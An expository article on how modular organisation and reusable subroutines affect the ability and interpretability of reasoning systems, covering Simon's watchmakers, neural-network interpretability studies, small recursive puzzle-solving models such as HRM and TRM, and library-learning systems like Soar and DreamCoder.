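# Modular organisation and reusable subroutines in reasoning systems, and their effect on interpretability

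## What modules and subroutines are, and what it means to follow a system's reasoning

A reasoning system is anything that works from a problem to an answer through intermediate steps, such as a person doing arithmetic, a computer program or a neural network. Some work out every answer from scratch, while others build answers from stored parts, which they reuse when a new problem contains a familiar piece. Programmers have organised software this way for well over half a century, mostly because large programs become unmanageable otherwise. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long hoped that the same organisation would make machines both more capable and easier to understand, but evidence for one benefit need not be evidence for the other.

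The basic unit is the module, a part of a system whose pieces interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest, so that people can study or replace it separately. The idea owes much to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, whose *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) described complex systems as parts within parts and identified the parts by how intensely they interact. A biologist finds the organelles in a cell by looking, while a sociologist finds families and villages by charting who talks to whom. The two methods usually agree because things that interact a lot tend to sit close together, but Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interaction at great distances. In neural networks, too, there is little reason to expect the pieces of a module to sit side by side.

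In practice, people use the word "modularity" loosely. The 2023 survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* repeats a quip that modularity in neural networks is like beauty in art, in that everyone agrees it matters but nobody can define it.

### One calculation, written twice

Suppose someone wants to know which of two points on a grid lies nearer to the origin, (3, 4) or (5, 2), and has only addition and comparison to work with. By Pythagoras it is enough to compare 3² + 4² with 5² + 2². In primitive steps:

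```
a = 3 + 3 + 3
b = 4 + 4 + 4 + 4
c = 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5
d = 2 + 2
near = a + b
far  = c + d
answer: near < far
```

With a named helper:

```
square(n) = the sum of n copies of n

near = square(3) + square(4)
far  = square(5) + square(2)
answer: near < far
```

Both versions compare 25 with 29, so (3, 4) is nearer. The helper `square` is a subroutine, a procedure that a programmer defines once and calls wherever it is needed. The caller has to remember its name, as the textbook section *Black Boxes* says, and also know that it takes one number and returns that number's square. This knowledge of the input and output is the interface. The body is the code that computes the result, and the caller can ignore it.

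A reader of the version with the helper can therefore check one definition and accept the four calls without counting the fives, as a reader of the long version must. But they have to trust that `square` returns the right value for every input it will receive, and this one fails for a point at (−3, 4) because nobody can add up −3 copies of −3. A miscount in the long version affects only one line, but a mistake in the definition makes all four squares wrong, though fixing it takes only one correction.

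The SICP Comparison Edition's *Procedures Functions as Black-Box Abstractions*, part of a standard programming textbook, gives the same squaring helper two different bodies. One multiplies x by itself. The other takes the logarithm of x, doubles it, and reverses the logarithm. According to the textbook, the two should be indistinguishable by the values they return. This holds for positive numbers, up to rounding, but in JavaScript the logarithm of −3 is NaN ("not a number"), so the second version returns NaN instead of 9. Even in a textbook example of a black box, then, the body matters for some inputs. The same passage adds that dividing a program into parts does not by itself produce modules, since anyone can split a program into its first ten lines, its next ten, and so on. Each part must do an identifiable task that other parts can use.

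A library is the set of subroutines, lemmas (small proved results that longer proofs can cite), tools or skills that a system keeps between problems. Reuse means using a stored part on a later problem than the one it was made for, as when `square` is in the library and a later program for computing areas calls it. Calling `square` four times within a single calculation does not count as reuse.

### Where the organisation can lie

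Modular structure is easiest to find in what a system writes. A language model may produce a program full of helper functions, or a proof full of lemmas, that people can read, run and test. But this output is different from the computation that produced it. For code, the difference hardly affects whether the answer is right, because the code can run without the model. It matters more when a model explains its own choice, since the explanation may be wrong about how the model made that choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the system actually computes.

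Engineers can also build organisation into the architecture, which sets out before training which components exist and which feed into which. For example, they can give a network several sub-networks and a switch between them, but this does not guarantee that each sub-network ends up with one recognisable job. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) separate structural decomposition, which follows the architecture, from semantic decomposition, which preserves what the model does. In ordinary software, the boundaries between parts come with contracts about behaviour, which let an engineer reason about one part at a time. The boundaries between a network's layers have no such contracts, and Lee and colleagues consider it unclear whether these boundaries mark meaningful units at all.

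The hardest place to look is the learned weights, where any organisation arose in training and nobody put it there on purpose.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations carried out by small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, but in an ordinary trained model they stay the same from one input to the next. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

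Most large language models are transformers, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the layers along a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the channel and adds to it without overwriting what was there. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and has just reached "Aunt" again, a head can match the two occurrences of "Aunt" and carry "Sally" forward, which raises its score as the next word. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks are ordinary layers of neurons that work on one position at a time, and much of the more abstract processing seems to happen there.

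Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, attention heads and whole layers don't always correspond to single computations. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several.

In a toy example, two neurons represent three features, each with its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point along that feature's direction. When one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and the information is lost, so the arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies interference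 and neurons with several meanings as drawbacks of superposition in general.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network's computations can be separable even when no neuron is specialised. They test for this with double dissociation, in which disabling one part of the network harms task A but not task B, and disabling another part does the reverse.

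Ablation means disabling part of a system to see what stops working. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, applied it to individual weights. They trained networks on two separate additions, a + b and c + d, with different inputs and outputs for each. Then they froze the weights and searched for a sparse set of them that could still compute a + b. When they deleted that set from a simple feedforward network, accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d fell only to 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks had learned addition twice, in specialised parts that ablation could find, instead of learning one subroutine that both tasks shared. Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the obstacle, because a network that shares one adder must also learn to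 carry different numbers to it and back.

### Predicting, checking, locating and changing

Following a system's reasoning can mean being able to predict what the system will do, check whether it is right, find the part responsible for its behaviour, or change that part with the expected effect. Each of these abilities has its own measure, and the experiments suggest that they are at least partly separate, although people often treat them as one.

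For prediction the measure is correct forecasts, preferably set against the forecasts one could have made without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked language models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and collected both the answer and the model's explanation. A second model then forecast the answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

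(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in forecasts that the explanations provide. If forecasts go from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 9/30, or 0.3. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five forecasting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let four men die in a traffic dilemma, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

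The forecasters in that experiment were models, not people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such forecasters can make predictions without using the explanation. Subtracting their accuracy without an explanation partly guards against this, but it can't show that a person would benefit as much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave the forecasting task to human users as well as model judges, which tests more directly whether explanations help people.

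Checking is about people's accuracy and time. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students judge worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw one of four formats, all built from the same reasoning. With plain text they judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, and with a diagram of linked steps 85.6%. The diagram group was also faster, at 57.9 seconds per question against 64.7, but that difference was not statistically significant. The accuracy figures need some care, because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. A better guide is how often students found the exact faulty step, which rose from 66.1% to 85.2%. Layout alone, then, with the reasoning held fixed, made errors easier to find. (Researchers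 applied the same kind of measure to programs in the work on TroVE, a method by which a language model builds its own tools.)

Flawed reasoning is also harder to catch when it leads to a correct answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 participants checked reasoning least accurately in such cases.

Locating the part of a program that produces a behaviour may only require pointing to a line. In a neural network, the target is usually a circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim as finding minimal subnetworks. Size is one measure of a circuit, since a smaller one leaves less to read. But a small circuit is of little use unless ablating it damages the behaviour it is meant to explain and leaves others mostly intact. Even then, the result has been shown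 only for the inputs tested, and a circuit found on short sentences may not be the one the network uses on long ones.

When the goal is to change a system, the measure is whether edits succeed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used three scores. An edit that makes a model place Paris in Italy should change its answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases (such as "is situated in"), but the model should still place Marseille in France.

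Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model helps in choosing where to edit it, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The edits worked well, but their success had almost nothing to do with where the facts seemed to be stored. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence with noise, restores the original activations in one place, and measures how much of the right answer comes back. At the layer that a standard editing method changes by default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

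That may be too bleak as a general rule. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across the layers of two newer models and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Edit scores probably also overstate how well the methods work. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which success rates fell sharply when test conditions were closer to real use.

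### Why ability and legibility can come apart

Two questions apply to any organised system. The first is how the organisation affects the system's ability, with size and computation held fixed where such tests exist. This control matters because modular systems are often larger or spend more computation on each problem, and either could explain their gains. The second is how the organisation affects people's ability to predict, check, locate or change the system's reasoning.

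*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides a small indexing program into modules in two very different ways. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of the words in each line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The first division follows the processing steps of input, rotation, sorting and output. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others, so only one module, which contains several subroutines, depends on how the lines are stored. Changing the storage format therefore means changing every module in the first division but only one in the second.

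Parnas observed that the two divisions could still produce identical programs once assembled, with the same instructions in the same order. The programs would then have the same abilities, and the divisions would differ only in what they let people do with the program. Parnas thought the division by hidden decisions was easier to understand, but admitted that this was a subjective judgement. If implemented carelessly, a program divided that way would also run slower, because it would make a great many calls between modules.

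The reverse also seems possible, where modules are useful to a system but hard for people to interpret. Ordinary training selects a network for its outputs and doesn't directly select for readability, so useful modules could form that can't be found by inspecting single neurons. Likewise, a library might let a machine solve more problems even if the names of its helper functions are uninformative or misleading to a human reader.

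## Organisation compared with speed and size: Simon, Bostrom and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Simon traced both benefits, ability and ease of understanding, to one property he called near-decomposability. In a system that has it, the weak links between modules matter only in the long run. His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

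In the short run, each room settles almost independently of the others, and in the long run it responds only to their average temperatures. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon thought people can understand complex systems because of this structure, which lets them ignore most of the detail inside a part when they study how it affects the rest. People might be largely unable to understand a complex system that lacked it, because they would have to track every interaction at once. Simon left open how far the world is organised this way and how far people notice only the parts that are.

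### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrated the effect of organisation on ability with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Each of Hora's watches therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

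Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part, let q = 1 − p, and let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row. To reach n parts he must first reach n − 1 and then take one more step, and with probability p that step fails and he starts again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)

Solving this gives

E(n) = (1 − qⁿ) / (p·qⁿ)

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 steps for the 111 assemblies in a watch, so Tempus takes about 1,970 times as long.

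Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He multiplied three ratios, 1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, where 100 and 5 are the parts that Tempus and Hora lose in an average interruption. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each success takes ten steps, so his average attempt takes about 9.6. Counting only 5 nearly doubles the ratio, to about 3,800, and rounding accounts for the rest. Simon warned against taking the number seriously.

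The result depends heavily on p. If the phone never rings, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110, because joining subassemblies is extra work. Hora needs fewer steps only when interruptions come more often than about once in 5,000 parts. At one in 1,000, he needs about 1,120 steps to Tempus's 1,720, a modest advantage. Subassemblies help by limiting how much work an interruption destroys, so they are of little use when interruptions are rare.

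Even in Simon's story, speed can sometimes replace organisation. If Tempus has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interrupted at each part, whatever his pace, then working ten times as fast still leaves him nearly 200 times slower than Hora. But real phone calls arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast he works. Working ten times as fast would then mean a tenth of the interruptions per part, and his 1,720 steps would take as long as 172 at his ordinary pace, so he would easily beat Hora.

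Simon extended the argument to problem solving, where a partial result that the solver can recognise as progress plays the role of a stable subassembly. If a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, blind search has to try half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. But the clicks are information from the lock, and organising the search better would not help with a silent safe. The problem must be divisible into parts, and the solver needs some sign that a part is right. Simon also said that past experience can guide search, since a solver can retry whatever worked on a similar problem. DreamCoder, a program that builds its own library, depends on this.

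### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), described three ways in which a system might exceed human intelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is best at tasks that divide into parallel parts. It improves with more members or with better organisation of the members it has.
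- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

Bostrom thought the three would be good at different tasks, but that each could eventually produce the others and so accomplish the same things indirectly.

Adding members can help less than adding speed. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them pointed out that the available evidence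 fits both explanations.

In principle, quality may also reduce to speed. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can perform any computation, and so could eventually compute whatever a quality superintelligence computes. In practice, the person would first need the right instructions, which may be hard to find, and would also make mistakes. At one slip per thousand steps, the chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly is about 1 in 22,000. Tempus has the same problem, and the remedy is to work as Hora does, checking each stage and keeping it before starting the next.

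Even without those practical difficulties, speed and organisation affect search time differently as problems get harder. Each extra dial multiplies the number of trials by 100 on the silent safe but adds only 50 on the clicking safe. A machine a million times faster could handle only three more dials on the silent safe in the same time.

Sorting a list is a less artificial case. Comparing every item with every other takes roughly n² comparisons. A program that splits the list in half, calls itself on each half and merges the results takes roughly n log₂ n. For 1,000 items the second method needs about 100 times fewer comparisons, and for a million items about 50,000 times fewer. The objection still holds for any single list, because a large enough increase in speed would make up the difference, but no fixed increase would do so for lists of every length.

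### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of his field. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In chess, massive search defeated programs based on human knowledge of the game, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge tends to help at first, which is why researchers like it, but he argued that it later holds the system back as computing gets cheaper.

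In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported results that fit this view. Their transformers' prediction error fell smoothly and predictably as they increased model size, training data and computation. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered much less.

Neither argument rules out a benefit from organisation. Sutton objected to structure that people design by hand, and he favoured search and learning because both keep improving with more computation. A library that a system learns for itself would count as learning. The scaling results reveal little about how large networks organise themselves internally as they train, so some of the benefit of size could come from better organisation. Testing this requires models of equal size with differently arranged parts.

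### Two modules at two speeds

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers a chance to run such a test. It presented a network of only 27 million parameters that outscored much larger language models on some puzzles, which Wang and colleagues credited to a design inspired by the brain. The model (HRM) has two recurrent modules. The fast, low-level module updates its state at every step, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the state of the slow module. The slow, high-level module updates once after the fast one has taken several steps, using the result of those steps. This update gives the fast module a new starting point. Wang and colleagues described the slow module as handling abstract planning and the fast one detailed computation. The network reads its answer from the slow module's state.

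In an outer loop, HRM works on the same puzzle up to 16 times, starting each pass from the state in which the last one ended. During training, the network receives a correction after every pass.

One of the tests was ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two or three worked examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It scored 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. HRM also solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes, after training on 1,000 examples of each. The language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

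An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, and HRM scored nearly twice that. But HRM differs from the transformer both in its two modules and in its repeated passes with a learned stopping rule, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the trained model, where the slow module's activity varied along about 90 effective dimensions and the fast module's along about 30. In an untrained copy, both figures were close to 41. The trained ratio of about 3 was similar to the ratio of 2.25 measured between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The researchers acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational and that nobody had yet shown the hierarchy to be necessary.

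ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In its ablations, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning, and the two performed equally with a single outer pass. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, so even those 5 points may not be due to the hierarchy.

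The outer loop made a much larger difference. A second pass added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of the benefit came from using extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, even when both used only one pass to answer. The Poggio Lab at MIT describes a similar result on Sudoku, where eight layers of the fast module, run repeatedly, did about as well as four fast layers and four slow ones.

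ARC Prize also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification number, not the worked examples. It must learn during training which rule belongs to each number, so the training data includes the test puzzles' worked examples, though not their final answers. When the team removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's ability on ARC thus came from fitting the puzzles it was tested on, and it could not attempt a puzzle whose number was not in its training data.

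### One network, then one state

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the repeated passes and removed most of the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network of two layers, with 7 million parameters in most versions and 5 million in the best one for Sudoku. It carries two states between steps, a current answer y and a set of working notes z, and calls the same network to update both. With x as the puzzle, one round looks like this:

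```
repeat 6 times:   z = net(x, y, z)
then:             y = net(y, z)
```

The network's job depends on whether the puzzle is among its inputs. It is therefore a subroutine with two uses, whereas HRM had a separate module for each. The designer built this sharing in, while the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice because nothing forced reuse. The shared network solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 82.4% for two separate networks with twice the parameters. Adding layers also lowered the score, as did replacing parts of the network with a mixture of experts (many sub-networks, of which a router uses a few at a time). Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected that the larger versions overfitted, meaning that they memorised a training set of only 1,000 puzzles. If so, these results may not carry over to models trained on plenty of data.

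TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won the first paper prize in that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Having two states did seem to matter, though, as the Sudoku score dropped to 71.9% with one state and was 77.6% with seven.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to do without the second state. In their model, STRM, the single state has 512 channels, and each channel keeps a running average of the network's outputs:

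new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × latest output

The rate a differs from channel to channel. When a = 1, the channel holds only the latest output. When a = 1/49, the slowest rate in the Sudoku model, an output from 30 calls ago still has more than half the weight of the newest. The network reads every channel at each step, but the final answer comes only from the slower half of the channels.

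With the same data, parameters and computation, STRM solved 92.1% of the hard Sudokus at its best, against 88.3% for a retrained TRM. TRM got worse late in training and finished at 77.3%, while STRM finished at 91.2%. On a collection of six kinds of pencil puzzle, STRM scored 84.7% and TRM 76.3%. They scored about the same on mazes. This comparison held both size and computation fixed, which ARC Prize's earlier test did not.

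The ablations suggest that Wang and colleagues were partly right about speed. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging, Sudoku accuracy fell from 91.2% to 55.0%. Using one moderate rate for all channels brought it back to 81.9%, and varying the rate across channels added the remaining 9 points. Letting the answer draw on fast channels as well as slow ones lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A mixture of fast and slow memory therefore helps on Sudoku, but does not require separate modules or even separate states.

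The table gives percentages from Jolicoeur-Martineau and Glass and colleagues, with STRM and the retrained TRM at their best checkpoints on Sudoku and mazes.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM, as published | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM, retrained by Glass and colleagues | 5–7 million | 88.3 | 94.5 | – | – |
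| STRM | 5–7 million | 92.1 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

Much of TRM's improvement on mazes probably came from better training data. The original code rotated and reflected each maze together with its solution. But a maze can have several shortest paths, and the transformed solution often broke the rule used to choose among them in the test set. Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, and the gain of about nine points was larger than most of the differences between architectures measured in these experiments.

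STRM's November 2026 scores on ARC are the best so far for the small two-layer design. The Universal Reasoning Model, a plain looped transformer without a hierarchy, has reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice the layers and twice the training. Large models were already ahead of all of these in October 2025, when Jolicoeur-Martineau listed Grok 4, at 1.7 trillion parameters, with 66.7% and 16.0%, and a custom system built on it with 79.6% and 29.4%. Those figures are over a year old, and large models can do better now. At the time, TRM did beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, which scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Arranging computation well can evidently greatly reduce the number of parameters needed for a narrow set of puzzles, but the highest scores still went to large general models, which did not need to train on each test puzzle first.

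### What these models compute inside

HRM and TRM don't write out intermediate steps, so following their reasoning means examining their internal states. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's provisional answers at each step and thought they resembled familiar methods. On Sudoku the model seemed to try possibilities and back out of dead ends, and on ARC it seemed to improve a grid gradually. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues instead that HRM makes a structured guess, and that its state can settle on a wrong answer that further passes don't change. The provisional grids look like a search in both accounts, so watching them isn't enough to decide between the two.

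Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a released version of TRM on 400 puzzles. It scored 40.00% under the official procedure, which has the model answer 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. With only one copy, it scored 29.25%. With voting, the first round of recursion gave 38.25%, and later rounds raised this only to 40.50%. Repetition matters far more on Sudoku, where STRM's score rose from 85.1% with 8 passes to 96.7% with 64. The depth of reasoning the architecture allows is therefore a poor guide to how much a given task uses.

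When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random identification number, its score fell to zero. They suggest that the number may retrieve a small program specific to that puzzle, which the shared network then carries out. But they inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not look for such programs inside it.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined HRM's internals. They first confirmed that a single-state recurrent transformer of similar size solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM, so they had no reason to think the hierarchy made HRM better at the puzzles. They then asked whether the hierarchy made the model easier to study.

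On Sudoku the two modules roughly matched their descriptions. The slow module held the developing solution, and freezing its state from early on lowered accuracy per cell by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast module's state had almost no effect. On mazes the roles changed. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast module's state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onward. The same swap in the slow module did little until the final step. The fast module held the route, so someone who trusted the labels "planning" and "detail" would have intervened on the wrong module.

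They had less success within each module. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read facts from the activations, such as whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and the probes were right almost 90% of the time. But deleting the directions the probes used did no more damage than deleting random ones. The model therefore did not seem to depend on the information in that form, even though it was present.

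They also tried sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference well within chance. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the hierarchy may be worth keeping for interpretability because it provides two states that researchers can alter separately. Researchers still have to work out what each state does for every new task.

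## DreamCoder: a program that builds its own library

HRM and TRM keep only their weights between puzzles, and researchers have trouble finding separate parts in those weights. A system can instead store what it learns as rules or code that anyone can read. Soar, a problem-solving program from the early 1980s, does this with if–then rules that propose actions, rank them and carry them out. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

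*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how Soar turns the result of a subgoal into a new rule, called a chunk. Suppose a robot is heading for the kitchen and no rule ranks the two doors in front of it. Soar creates a subgoal, simulates going through each door, and finds that the left one leads closer to the kitchen. It then traces back through the rules that produced this result to find which facts about the original situation they used, such as the robot's current room, its destination and where the left door leads. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the preference for the left door becomes its action. The next time the robot faces this choice, Soar applies the rule without creating a subgoal. The rule still works if someone repaints the room, because the reasoning didn't use the colour of the walls.

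### The utility problem

Soar has to check its rules against the current situation, including the many that turn out not to apply. Suppose one rule takes 1 millisecond to check at each decision and saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies. If it applies once in 50 decisions, the system spends 50 milliseconds on checking to save 200. If it applies once in 1,000, the system spends 1,000 milliseconds to save 200 and would run faster without the rule. Adding correct rules to a library can therefore make a system slower, which researchers call the utility problem.

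Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the general condition that the total benefit of applying a piece of knowledge must outweigh the total computation spent testing whether it applies. They designed their own system, PRODIGY, to learn selectively.

Another remedy is to make each rule faster to use. Learning can flatten a well-organised chain of reasoning into one long list of conditions, which may take longer to check than the original reasoning. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* presents a version of Soar's learning in which using a learned rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This guarantee helps little with rules that seldom apply, since they replace hardly any problem solving.

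*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) reports that creating chunks now adds very little overhead and that the gains far exceed it. But matching rules still takes significantly more computation as Soar's working memory holds more information, so Soar keeps its long-term factual knowledge in a separate store.

### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) stores functions, whereas Soar stores rules. Most of its tasks consist of a few example inputs and outputs. For instance, given that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", it should find a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." It starts with a small set of basic functions, called primitives, such as addition or taking the first item of a list. It then repeatedly searches for solutions, extends its library and trains a neural network to guide the next search.

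In the search phase, DreamCoder assembles programs from its current library and runs each one on the task's examples. The neural network uses the examples to estimate which functions a solution is likely to contain, so DreamCoder can try the most probable programs first. DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions per task, preferring those that are short when written with the current library.

DreamCoder next looks for pieces that several solutions share. This is harder than looking for repeated text, because a shared piece may appear only after DreamCoder rewrites the programs. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Each goes through its list one item at a time, and its arithmetic is part of the code that does this. If DreamCoder rewrites both programs so that the arithmetic is a separate function, the remaining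 code is identical. That shared code is `map`, a standard function that applies any operation to every item in a list.

Refactoring means rewriting a program without changing what it does, and in this example there are about 10¹⁴ ways to do it. DreamCoder limits the number of steps between a program and its rewritten form, and it stores the versions in a structure where they share common parts. This structure has about a million nodes and takes a few minutes to compute.

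It then has to decide which shared pieces are worth keeping. For this it uses description length, and looks for the library that minimises

size of the library + total size of the solutions, rewritten to use it

The following example simplifies one from Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*:

```
before                      after
3 + (2 + 4) × 2             f(2 + 4, 2)
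3 + 4 × (3 + x)             f(4, 3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))       2 × f(x, 2 + 1)

library:  f(a, b) = 3 + a × b
```

If we count each number, variable, operator and function name as a symbol, the three programs on the left contain 23 symbols and those on the right contain 17. The body of `f` adds 5, which makes 22, so keeping `f` saves one symbol. Each use of `f` saves two symbols, so two uses would have saved only four, fewer than the body adds. DreamCoder measures length in bits instead of symbols. Using a function with probability p adds −log₂ p bits, so common functions add fewer bits than rare ones. In either unit, a function must save more than its definition adds to be kept in the library, which partly addresses the utility problem.

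Finally, DreamCoder trains the neural network half on tasks it has solved and half on tasks it invents. To invent a task, it builds a random program from its library and runs it to produce outputs. It then searches for a solution as if the task were real, and trains the network to predict the solution it finds. Ellis and colleagues call these tasks dreams. DreamCoder needs them because a typical training set has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train the network. As the library grows, the invented tasks become more varied and more like the real ones.

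### Why stored functions shorten the search

Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. If a solution takes 12 steps and each could be any of 20 primitives, there are

20¹² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ candidates

Suppose that learning adds five functions, and that the same solution now takes only four steps:

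25⁴ ≈ 390,000 candidates

At a million candidates per second, the first search would take up to 130 years and the second less than half a second. A computer would have to be about ten billion times faster to finish the first search as quickly as the second.

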